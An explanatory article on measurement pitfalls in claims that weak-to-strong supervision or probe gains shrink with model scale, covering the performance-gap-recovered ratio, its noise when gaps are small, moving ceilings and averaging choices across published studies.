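# Measurement pitfalls in claims that supervision or probe gains shrink with model scale

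## What does it mean to say that gains shrink with scale?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its scale is the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or the amount of computation used to train it. Larger models usually contain more information, and researchers commonly use two techniques to study whether that information can be extracted. In weak supervision, they train a large model to do a task using error-ridden labels from a smaller model or another unreliable source. In probing, they train a small classifier on the network's internal state to test whether that state contains a given piece of information. Some studies report that one or the other of these techniques helps less as models grow.

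A claim that gains shrink with scale compares the gain at one model size with the gain at another, and each gain is a difference from a baseline. The comparison can mislead because the models differ in more than size, and because the baseline may have changed too. Researchers also use "gain" for several quantities that may not all shrink together.

### Weak-to-strong training

The standard experiment on weak supervision comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which studies how humans might supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, a small model supervises a large one. The experiment takes three rounds of fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a particular task).

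A weak-to-strong experiment first fine-tunes a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels. Finally, the experiment fine-tunes the original version of the larger model on correct labels. This produces the strong ceiling, whose score represents what the larger model can do with good teaching. The experiment uses correct labels for scoring, although nobody would have them for the larger model's task in the situation it imitates.

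The three scores give the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student makes up 12 of them, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

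If weak labels only pick out a concept that the larger model already has, this might become easier as models grow, because the concept is more distinct. It could also become harder, because more rival concepts fit the same labels. Whether gains grow or shrink with scale therefore bears on whether human supervision would keep working on models much more capable than people.

There are theoretical arguments both for and against expecting gains to shrink with scale. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, starts from a result that the student beats its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without incurring additional error. A strong enough student could fit them, so the effect should disappear when the student is very strong and the teacher very weak. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman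 Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a sufficient condition, for squared-error loss, under which a larger student approximates an average over possible teachers, making it more likely to beat the teacher it had. Early evidence went against the forum post's prediction, at least over the model sizes available. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller students did, even though a larger network has more capacity to memorise errors. They warned that this might not last, since future models may be very good at predicting what humans will say.

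### Probes and how to score them

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe takes such a list as its input. To build one for, say, the truth of statements, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements through the model, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

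score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations. Training adjusts only the w's and b and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe can separate true from false statements that it wasn't trained on, then the activations contain information that correlates with truth and that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses that information.

A common metric for probes is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement has the higher score in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't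 require a cut-off between "true" and "false".

The two techniques overlap. Burns and colleagues trained probes with correct labels as a check on their students, and in one vision experiment the student was a linear probe trained on weak labels. In that case, the gain from weak supervision and the accuracy of a probe are nearly the same measurement, so the same problems distort both.

### The trends in the founding study

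Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They ran the experiment on three kinds of task, and the pattern of results was different for each.

On 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR rose with the size of the student. It was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% with the largest students. These figures are medians across the tasks, and some individual datasets behaved differently.

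On chess puzzles, where the model must name the best move, the trend ran the other way. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but with the smallest supervisors it was near zero and the students' accuracy hardly changed with their size. (How much of that fall comes from the student, and how much from a rising ceiling, is a question about the ratio itself.)

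The third task was reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. PGR was around 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the two models were similar in size. Using larger students did not meaningfully improve it.

So the founding study does not show a general law that gains shrink or grow with scale. It also has evidence that the trend depends partly on the training method. When the authors added a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, the same change did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The added term therefore made the trend with student size much steeper, even though the models were the same.

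The work dates from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones it used. Outsiders have the code but cannot repeat the sweep because the preference data were proprietary.

### What open models have added

The replications on open models cover much narrower ranges of model size, and most were designed to study something other than the effect of student size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks, but every student had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show how student size affects the gains. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* used a single pair, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. It confirms that students beat their supervisors on most datasets, but one pair can't show whether the gains shrink with scale.

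In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) came closer to the original design by building many pairs of Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They concluded that their own method, which combines several weak supervisors into one, helped at all sizes except where the models were too small to learn anything useful. But this compares methods at each size, and one method can beat another at every size while the benefit of both declines as models grow.

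*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) states explicitly, again for a new method, that larger students improved more. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more under a 3-billion supervisor than a 3-billion student did under a 1.5-billion supervisor. But the supervisor changed along with the student, and supervisors matter a good deal. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues found with GPT-2 and Pythia models that the same student does better under a supervisor of greater capacity.

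Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, held model size fixed and varied the amount of pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of one 6.9-billion-parameter model and 317 of a 7-billion one, saved at successive points in pretraining, and used each as a student under a supervisor of about 1 billion parameters. The early snapshots failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones beat it, after which accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. Student accuracy also closely followed the accuracy of a linear probe on the same snapshot, with an R² of about 0.90 in one setting (probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy). This is partly expected, because the students were linear classifiers on top of a frozen network, which makes them similar to probes trained on weak labels. The experiment shows that model size and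 amount of pretraining are different variables, and a comparison across sizes easily mixes them.

The closest result to a decline with student size comes from a neighbouring field, *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) applied distillation during pretraining, with equal amounts of text for teacher and student. Every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text of the kind it had trained on, but learning from smaller teachers still helped on unfamiliar text and downstream tasks. Weak teachers can therefore appear to harm or help large students, depending on whether a study measures only prediction of familiar text or only downstream tasks.

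PGR remains in use, mostly as a target for new methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Existing methods, which two of the researchers had tuned for a week, reached a PGR of 0.23, while methods devised by a team of AI agents reached 0.97. The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. This doesn't establish that the gain shrank with scale, because the dataset, training setup and measure all changed along with the model. The researchers also suspect that they failed to elicit the large model's preferences properly.

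### Three quantities with one name

In the weak-to-strong experiment, "the gain" can mean the student's score minus the weak supervisor's, in percentage points, or it can mean performance gap recovered (PGR), which is that difference as a share of the whole gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. An author may instead look at the shortfall, the ceiling minus the student's score, and describe a growing shortfall as a shrinking gain. The gain in points and the shortfall add up to the whole gap, which can itself change with scale, so you can't infer how the other two measures changed from one alone.

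In an invented example, a supervisor that scores 60% teaches a small student, which reaches 70% against a ceiling of 80%. The same supervisor teaches a large student, which reaches 74% against a ceiling of 95%. From the small student to the large one, the gain over the supervisor rises from 10 to 14 points, PGR falls from 50% to 40%, and the shortfall from the ceiling more than doubles, from 10 to 21 points. Three papers could each report a different one of these trends, and each would be correct about the quantity it named.

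Real results diverge in the same way. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained one student, Qwen-14B, under two supervisors: GPT-2, which is old and small, and Qwen-1.8B, which is better. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning on three question-answering datasets, with point differences calculated from the paper's reported accuracies.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student minus weak (points) | PGR | Ceiling minus student (points) |
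|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 13.2 | 46% | 15.5 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 4.3 | 45% | 5.3 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 1.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 1.9 | 18% | 9.1 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 4.8 | 21% | 17.7 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 2.2 | 21% | 8.4 |

With the better supervisor, the gain in points and the shortfall on SciQ both drop by two-thirds, while PGR barely changes. The pattern on CosmosQA is similar. On BoolQ, the gain in points and PGR both rise. The student is the same throughout, so the table can't show the effect of student size, but it does show how much the conclusion about whether gains shrink depends on the measure used.

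The shortfall can also be negative, meaning that the student outscores the "ceiling", because the ceiling is only the score of one training run. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's PGR on school mathematics problems rose from 7% to 120% as its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. Those figures imply a ceiling of about 80.4%, roughly a point below the student's final accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) also reports a student that passed the ceiling on the harder problems of a mathematics benchmark.

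The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. The usual baseline is the weak supervisor, but the student is a larger model, so part of the difference between their scores can come from size. Agrawal and colleagues controlled for this. They trained 7-billion-parameter students on a mixture of weak labels and the correctly labelled examples that had taught the supervisor, and they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on those correct examples alone. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the student scored 62.9% and its supervisor 61.7%, a gain of 1.2 points. The control also scored 62.9%, so the weak labels added nothing relative to it.

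In a harder version of the test, the correct labels covered only easy questions and the exam covered only hard ones. The student beat its supervisor by 22.9 points and the control by 6.9. So the weak labels did contribute in this version, although most of the 22.9-point lead came from the student being a better model. A claim about shrinking gains has to specify its baseline, because the advantage from size alone will also change with scale.

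### The same ambiguity in probes

A probe's raw AUROC is the simplest measure to plot against model size, but part of that score may not depend on the model's internals. If false statements in the dataset tend to be longer, or to contain the word "never", a classifier that sees only the text will also do well. A second measure subtracts the score of such a text-only baseline, leaving what the activations add. A third is the probe's score on shifted data, meaning examples from a different topic or format than its training data, which tests whether the probe has learned the intended concept or a pattern specific to one dataset.

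When every model reads the same texts and the baseline classifier is also the same, the baseline is constant, so subtracting it cannot change the direction of a trend. The baseline can vary when the texts are the models' own answers, as they would be for a deception probe. For example, a small model's probe might have a raw AUROC of 0.85 against a text-only baseline of 0.70, while a large model's probe has 0.92 against 0.84. The large model's baseline could be higher because its dishonest answers have a more recognisable style. The raw score rises by 0.07, but the margin over the baseline falls from 0.15 to 0.08. On shifted data, the small model's probe might score 0.78 and the large model's 0.70, or the reverse. The raw score is the right measure for someone who only wants a detector that works on similar data. The margin and the score on shifted data are more relevant to whether larger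 models represent a concept more clearly.

### Faked and hidden declines

A decline in gains can be an artifact, meaning that it comes from the measurement and not from the models. In the SciQ rows above, GPT-2 was 28.7 points below the ceiling and Qwen-1.8B was 9.6 points below it, and the student recovered a little under half of the gap in each case. If a research group moved to a better supervisor whenever it moved to a larger student, and reported its gains in points, it could find a steep decline only because the gap had shrunk.

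An artifact can also hide a real decline. EleutherAI found that supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four of its datasets, where the benefit of weak labels could collapse without visibly changing the scores. The improvement with student size in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* could hide a decline in a less obvious way, because the supervisor changes along with the student. Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor might help a 7-billion student less than a 3-billion one, but switching to a 3-billion supervisor for the larger student could more than make up the loss, so the larger student would still do better. Detecting the decline would require comparing the 3-billion and 7-billion students under the same 1.5-billion supervisor.

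## Why is the recovered-gap ratio unstable when two models are close?

A fair comparison of student sizes keeps the supervisor fixed, so the smallest students are often only a little more capable than the supervisor. For these students, the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling is small, and PGR divides by that gap. A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.5 when it is 2 points. Errors of a point or more are common on the test sets these studies use, so a PGR computed on a small gap can be mostly noise.

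### How errors in the three scores reach the ratio

Write S for the student's score, W for the weak supervisor's and C for the strong ceiling. D is the gap, C − W, and P is the PGR, (S − W)/D. Each score contains some error, because a test is only a sample of the questions that a model could face. For a small error e, the effect on the ratio depends on which score contains it:

- If S is too high by e, the numerator grows and PGR rises by e/D.
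- If C is too high by e, the denominator grows and PGR falls by P × e/D.
- If W is too high by e, the numerator and the denominator both shrink, and PGR falls by (1 − P) × e/D.

When the three errors are independent, their variances (average squared errors) add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

var(PGR) ≈ [var(S) + (1 − P)² var(W) + P² var(C)] / D²

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in PGR.

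An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 0.0126. Suppose that all three scores have this error and that the true PGR is 0.5. The numerator of the formula is then 1.5 × 0.0126², and its square root is 0.0155. Dividing by a gap of 0.20 gives PGR a standard error of about 0.08. Dividing by a gap of 0.02 gives about 0.77, so a measured PGR of 0.5 is compatible with both a student that learned nothing and one that matched its ceiling. Reducing the standard error to 0.08 at the smaller gap would take 100 times as many questions, or 100,000.

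### Shared questions and repeated training

The three models' errors are usually correlated because researchers score all three on the same questions, and this makes PGR more stable. The coefficients 1, −(1 − P) and −P add up to zero, so if a test happens to be easy and every score rises by the same amount, PGR doesn't change. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of PGR is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

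How much this helps depends on how similar the models are. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five small supervisors from different model families to judge answers to science questions. A typical pair of supervisors agreed on about 75% of the test. Since each was right about 70% of the time, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between their errors. With that correlation, the standard error would fall only from 0.77 to about 0.60.

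Nearly identical models share far more of their right and wrong answers. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes twelve training runs of one competition entry, with different random seeds and amounts of training data. All twelve runs got the same 92.0% of the test items right and the same 1.8% wrong, so only 6.2% of the items depended on the run. Comparing two such runs would cancel most of the error from the choice of items. A supervisor and a ceiling from different families won't be that similar.

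Using the same test set for both models also doesn't remove the random variation that comes from training. Fine-tuning depends on a random seed, which sets things such as the order of the examples, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own answers, tested one majority-voting method with three seeds on the same 175 problems. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11, for a net gain of 9. The other two seeds produced net losses of 10 (19 learned, 29 lost) and 6 (18 learned, 24 lost).

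Dividing by a small gap also magnifies variation across seeds. Cui and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds, on the science questions and on a second task, picking out details such as restaurant names from a user's request. On the science questions, the gaps were 17 to 21 points, and the standard deviation of PGR across seeds was between 0.02 and 0.09 without the added confidence term. On the second task, the gaps were 7 to 10 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.08 and 0.72. The largest standard deviation came from a student with an average PGR of −0.07 on a gap of 8 points.

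Even these figures are probably too small. They match the standard deviation of the student's score divided by the gap, a calculation that treats the weak score and the ceiling as exact. Training more students wouldn't remove the error in those two scores. If the PGR is 0.5 and all three scores have the same standard error, 58% of the PGR's original standard error would remain even with an unlimited number of student runs.

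### When the gap is close to zero

The variance formula assumes that the error in the gap is small compared with the gap itself. That assumption fails with a true gap of 2 points and the errors in the example above, because the measured gap has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the measured gap is negative about 13% of the time. It is within half a point of zero about 12% of the time, including some of the negative cases, and a student one point above its supervisor would then have a PGR above 2 or below −2.

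The ratio therefore has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the standard model, where the errors are normal, the tails are so heavy that the ratio has no mean. Doubling a large PGR threshold only about halves the chance of exceeding it, which is too slow a decline for the average to converge. Averaging PGRs over many runs of the experiment doesn't give a stable estimate, because sooner or later a near-zero gap produces a value that swamps the rest.

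Fieller's method gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. If r is the true ratio, then S − (1 − r)W − rC should be zero apart from error. The 95% interval contains every r for which this quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The table compares these intervals with those from the variance formula, for a measured PGR of 0.5 and independent errors of 1.26 points in each score.

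| Gap (points) | Interval from the variance formula | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 5 | −0.11 to 1.11 | −0.35 to 1.35 |
| 4 | −0.26 to 1.26 | −1.08 to 2.08 |
| 2 | −1.02 to 2.02 | every value |

The two methods give similar intervals when the gap is wide, but start to differ at around 5 points. Below 3.5 points, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the gap, the gap is not significantly different from zero. Arbitrarily large ratios then can't be ruled out, so Fieller's interval has no limits.

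Guo and Yang (2024) report such a case in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. One of their tasks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracies were very low, with ceilings of 7% to 13%, because the prompt required the numerical answer before any explanation. With Mistral-7B (11.6%) supervising Llama3-8B, the ceiling was 12.6%, so the gap was one percentage point, or 13 of the 1,319 test questions. Plain fine-tuning gave the student 9.2%, and the reported PGR is −2.432.

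Fieller's interval for that number, treating the errors as independent, consists of everything below about 0 and everything above about 2.1. It has two parts because the student did worse than both of the models that define the gap, and a difference of 13 questions isn't enough to tell whether the ceiling is really above the supervisor. PGR is negative if it is, but if the ceiling is really below the supervisor, dividing one negative number by another gives a large positive ratio.

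### One weak score shared by a whole curve

Researchers studying student size typically train one supervisor and use its score in every ratio. Any error in that score affects the whole curve, and the effect is larger where the gap is smaller because the score appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

In this invented example, the supervisor's true accuracy is 60% and every student recovers exactly half of its gap, so the true curve is flat. The last two columns show the PGRs a researcher would compute if they measured the supervisor's accuracy as 1.5 points too low or too high, about one standard error on 1,000 questions. The other scores are exact.

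| Student | Ceiling | True PGR | Supervisor measured at 58.5% | Supervisor measured at 61.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 64% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

An unlucky low score produces a decline with student size, and an unlucky high score produces a steeper rise. Both curves are smooth, so they don't look like noise. Testing more sizes wouldn't reveal the problem, since every new point would share the same error. (If the supervisor is worse because its training went badly, its labels are worse as well and the student's score changes too. The example covers only errors of measurement.)

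The coefficient on the weak score is 1 − P, so error in that score affects PGR most when PGR is low and not at all when PGR is 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* provides a check on this by reporting results for DeepSeek models on both 500 questions from the MATH benchmark and the full set of 5,000. On the larger set, the supervisor's score dropped from 11.4% to 9.3%, and PGR fell in 12 of 13 training settings. The paper attributes the lower PGRs to the weaker supervisor.

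Most of the decline in PGR came from student scores that were too high on the 500 questions. In one setting, PGR fell from 119.5% on those questions to 98.5% on the full set. Changing only the student's score to its full-set value lowers PGR by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for changing only the ceiling and about 4 for changing only the supervisor's score. In another setting, PGR fell from 76% to 70%, even though the lower supervisor score by itself would have raised it to about 81%.

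### Why the noise tilts a trend

With a fixed supervisor, the gap is smallest for the smallest students, so their PGRs are the least reliable. On some tasks, PGRs are also unreliable for the largest students. Burns and colleagues found that on some datasets even models trained on correct labels eventually got worse with scale, which can close the gap again. The gap can also close in a study that enlarges the supervisor along with the student, if the task is easy enough for both to approach a perfect score.

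Noise in the smallest or largest student's PGR affects a fitted trend more than noise in the middle, because the end points have the most influence on the line's slope. Suppose there are five student sizes at equal intervals, and four of the PGR estimates have a standard error of 0.08 while the fifth has 0.77. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the estimated change in PGR from the smallest student to the largest has a standard error of 0.10 if the noisy point is in the middle and 0.62 if it is at either end. With a standard error of 0.62, a trend covering most of the scale from 0 to 1 could be chance.

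This affects a comparison in the vision experiment by Burns and colleagues. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise linear probes on two stronger vision models. The gap was 7.1 points and PGR was 57.8% for the less capable model, compared with 18.3 points and 41.5% for the more capable one. Taken at face value, these figures mean the stronger student recovered a smaller share of the gap.

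The test had 10,000 images, and the formula gives standard errors of about 0.08 for the first PGR and 0.03 for the second. If the test errors are independent, the drop of 0.16 is just under two standard errors. Allowing for the shared images raises that figure somewhat, and allowing for random variation between training runs lowers it somewhat. The drop suggests a decline, but the evidence is weak because there are only two points and most of the uncertainty is in one of them. On a test of 1,000 images, the same drop would have been well within the noise.

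### Invalid values and values above 100%

When the supervisor beats the ceiling, the gap is negative, and Guo and Yang call PGR invalid and print a dash instead of a value. This happened with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on two of four datasets. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%.

A dash is better than a meaningless number, but the rule for using one depends only on the sign of the gap. On HellaSwag the two scores were 0.3 points apart on 5,000 questions, well within the noise. If the supervisor had scored 88.8% instead, the gap would have been positive and the table would have shown a PGR of about −7 for plain fine-tuning and 4 for one of the new methods. The one-point gap on GSM8K passes the rule, and the table reports its PGRs to three decimal places. A stricter rule would require the gap to be distinguishable from zero, and GSM8K would get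 a dash too.

Values above 100% are treated more leniently, usually as successes. Some may be real, but noise also pushes measured values above 100% when the true value is near 100%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* covers four combinations of model family and benchmark. The best PGRs were 121%, 134% and 121% for gaps of 5.6, 8.2 and 9.4 points respectively, and 93% for a gap of 27.3 points.

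Each of those figures is the best of more than 20 settings, and picking the highest of many noisy values favours those with upward errors. For DeepSeek on MATH, the study ran 13 settings on both the 500-question and 5,000-question versions. Seven exceeded 100% on the smaller version and three did on the larger. The highest fell from 127% to 107% and no longer ranked first. On 500 questions, the standard error of a PGR near 100% is about 30 percentage points before allowing for shared questions, so none of the values from the smaller version was clearly above 100%. That version may be large enough to measure accuracy, but PGR needs more questions, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the smaller set is reliable for evaluating it.

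### What averaging can and can't repair

Single ratios are so noisy that most studies combine several, and the choice of average matters more than it would for ordinary scores. Guo and Yang's GSM8K results cover four pairs of models, with gaps of 1.0, 1.6, 6.8 and 6.8 points, and three training methods: plain fine-tuning, filtering out uncertain labels, and giving more weight to reliable ones. The table shows the four PGRs for each method combined in three ways. The last column is the sum of the four gains over the supervisor divided by the sum of the four gaps.

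| Method | Mean PGR | Median PGR | Pooled gains / pooled gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Filtering | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Re-weighting | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Re-weighting beats plain fine-tuning by 0.86 on the mean recovered-gap ratio, 0.14 on the median, and 0.31 on the pooled ratio. The mean is the least useful of the three because it comes almost entirely from the pair with the one-point gap.

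When several supervisors teach one student, Cui and colleagues compute a PGR against each supervisor and take the mean. Each PGR uses the same student score and ceiling, so only the errors in the weak scores average out. With five supervisors, equal gaps and a PGR of 0.5, averaging reduces the standard error by about 7%. The smallest gap also has the most influence on the mean, although the gaps in their experiments were similar enough for this to make little difference.

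Burns and colleagues used medians for their 22 language tasks, which limits the effect of any one extreme ratio. But a median can still be much less reliable at one end of a curve than at the other. Suppose all 22 tasks had 2-point gaps for the smallest student and 20-point gaps for the largest, with 1,000 questions each and the same true PGR. The standard error of the median would be roughly 0.2 for the smallest student and 0.02 for the largest. A median can also hide a decline that affects fewer than half of the tasks.

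Pooling is the most stable option when the gaps vary, because it weights each PGR by its gap, so a near-zero gap gets almost no weight. But the weights change with model size. Suppose PGR is 0.8 on one task and 0.2 on another at every model size. For a small student, the gaps are 10 points on the first task and 2 on the second, so the pooled PGR is 8.4/12, or 0.70. For a large student, the first gap is still 10 points but the second is 30, so the pooled PGR is 14/40, or 0.35. The pooled PGR halves even though the PGR on each task is unchanged.

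Dropping tasks with small gaps causes a cruder version of the same problem. In this example, a minimum gap of 5 points leaves only the first task for the small student, whose average PGR is then 0.8. Both tasks remain for the large student, whose average is 0.5.

Dropping pairs with small measured gaps also selects for errors. Suppose the true gap is 4 points, the minimum is 5, and the measured gap has a standard error of 1.8 points as before. The pair is kept only when the measured gap is at least 1 point too large, which happens about 29% of the time, and the average measured gap among kept pairs is about 6.1 points. On average, half of the 2.1-point excess comes from a weak score that is too low and half from a ceiling that is too high. These errors pull PGR towards 0.5, so a true value of 0.2 is measured as about 0.3 and a true value of 0.8 as about 0.7. Because this happens mainly with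 the smallest students, a method that recovers 20% at every size would seem to decline as students grow, and a method that recovers 80% would seem to improve.

Researchers can avoid this selection effect by using half of the test questions to decide which pairs have a large enough gap and the other half to compute PGR. The mix of tasks can still change with model size unless they use the same tasks at every size. They then have to drop a task for all students if its gap is too small for any one of them, which may leave few tasks to average for the smallest students.

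## What happens to the ratio when its reference points move?

PGR can fall as models grow even if every score is exact and the student's performance stays the same. PGR is the student's gain over the weak supervisor divided by the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling, and that ceiling usually rises with student size. Suppose a supervisor scores 20% and teaches three students of increasing size, all of which score 35%. If their ceilings are 50%, 70% and 90%, PGR falls from 15/30 (50%) to 15/50 (30%) to 15/70 (21%), entirely because the denominator grows.

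PGR can also rise while the student falls further below its ceiling. With a supervisor that scores 50%, a small student might reach 53% against a ceiling of 60%, and a large student 66% against a ceiling of 90%. PGR rises from 30% to 40%, but the shortfall grows from 7 points to 24.

With a single supervisor, whether PGR rises or falls depends on m, the number of points the student gains for each point the ceiling rises. If the smaller student's PGR is P, the larger student's PGR is a weighted average of m and P, so it is higher than P if m is higher than P. In the first example m is 0, and in the second it is 13/30, or 43%, which is above the smaller student's 30%. The table covers the usual case, where the ceiling rises and P is between 0 and 1.

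| Student's points per point of ceiling (m) | Gain over supervisor | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | falls | falls | grows |
| Between 0 and P | rises | falls | grows |
| Between P and 1 | rises | rises | grows |
| Above 1 | rises | rises | shrinks |

So a published decline in PGR is compatible with students that get better with size, provided they improve slowly enough relative to the ceiling.

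### Two readings of the chess result

The decline in PGR that Burns and colleagues found on chess puzzles resembles the first example. Their accuracy curves flatten as the student gets further ahead of its supervisor, while the ceiling keeps rising. With the smallest supervisors, the curves look flat throughout, but PGR was near zero there, so the decline is visible only with larger supervisors.

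The fraction of ability that the supervisor elicited shrank with scale. Larger models scored higher after training on correct labels, and training on weak labels recovered little of the difference. This fraction is the relevant quantity if the worry is that human supervision will leave most of a superhuman model's ability unused. But where the accuracy curve is flat, the gain over the supervisor in points did not fall, so it would be wrong to conclude that larger students learned less from the same labels. Multiplying PGR by the gap gives this gain. If PGR halves from 40% to 20% while the gap doubles from 15 points to 30, the gain is 6 points both times.

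Another experiment in the paper suggests that the failure to elicit was real. Instead of having the small supervisor label data for the largest student directly, the researchers trained a chain of models, in which each one labelled data for a somewhat larger one. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with student size, and PGR improved most for the larger students. The original supervisor and the ceilings were the same as before, so a moving reference point can't explain the improvement. The large students could have done better with that supervisor, and direct training on its labels didn't get them there. (The chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.)

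### One supervisor for every student, or a larger one each time

A study of student size can use the same supervisor throughout, or it can keep the ratio of supervisor size to student size constant, so that a student ten times larger gets a supervisor ten times larger. The two designs can produce different trends from the same models. In the invented results below, models A to D increase in size by equal steps. PGR is 50% when supervisor and student are one step apart, 30% at two steps and 20% at three.

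| Student | Ceiling | Score under A | PGR under A | Score under next model down | PGR under next model down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 55% | 47.5% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 49% | 30% | 62.5% | 50% |
| D | 85% | 49% | 20% | 77.5% | 50% |

Model A scores 40% when trained on correct labels. A researcher who used only A as the supervisor would report that PGR falls with scale and that students barely improve, while one who kept the ratio constant would report a stable PGR and students that improve by 15 points per step.

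The fixed supervisor is the better stand-in for human oversight, since people won't become more capable each time a lab trains a larger model. The constant ratio is more relevant to whether each generation in a chain of models can supervise the next. Burns and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each supervisor, so their results allow both comparisons. On chess, PGR rose with the supervisor's size and fell with the student's, so it could rise or fall when both grow. On the language tasks, PGR rose with both, so a study that enlarged them together would overstate the effect of student size.

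A constant size ratio also doesn't guarantee that the two models differ by the same amount at every scale. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which each model relies on a limited number of features and most of the error comes from noise in the supervisor's training labels. The student inherits the supervisor's errors in the features they share. In the other features, the errors act like independent noise, which averages out as the number of weak labels grows.

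In suitable units, the supervisor's error is d_w, the number of features it uses, and the student's error is

k + (d_w − k) × d_s/N

where k is the overlap between the two sets of features, d_s is the number that the student uses, and N is the number of weak labels. The paper's simulations set d_w to 200 and d_s to 100. With 1,000 weak labels, an overlap of 10 gives the student an error of 29, and an overlap of 90 gives it an error of 101. If the supervisor learned from 400 correct labels, the ceiling's error is about 14, so PGR is 92% in the first case and 53% in the second. If larger models in a family became more alike, PGR could therefore fall even at a constant size ratio.

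### The ceiling is an estimate

The strong ceiling is the score that one training method achieved with one supply of labels, and a better method may score higher. In their reward modeling experiments, Burns and colleagues added a round of training in which the large model learned to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without seeing the human ratings. This improved the students trained on weak labels, but it also improved the models trained on correct labels, so the original ceiling had been too low. PGR still rose by about 10–20% when the researchers compared the new students with the new ceiling.

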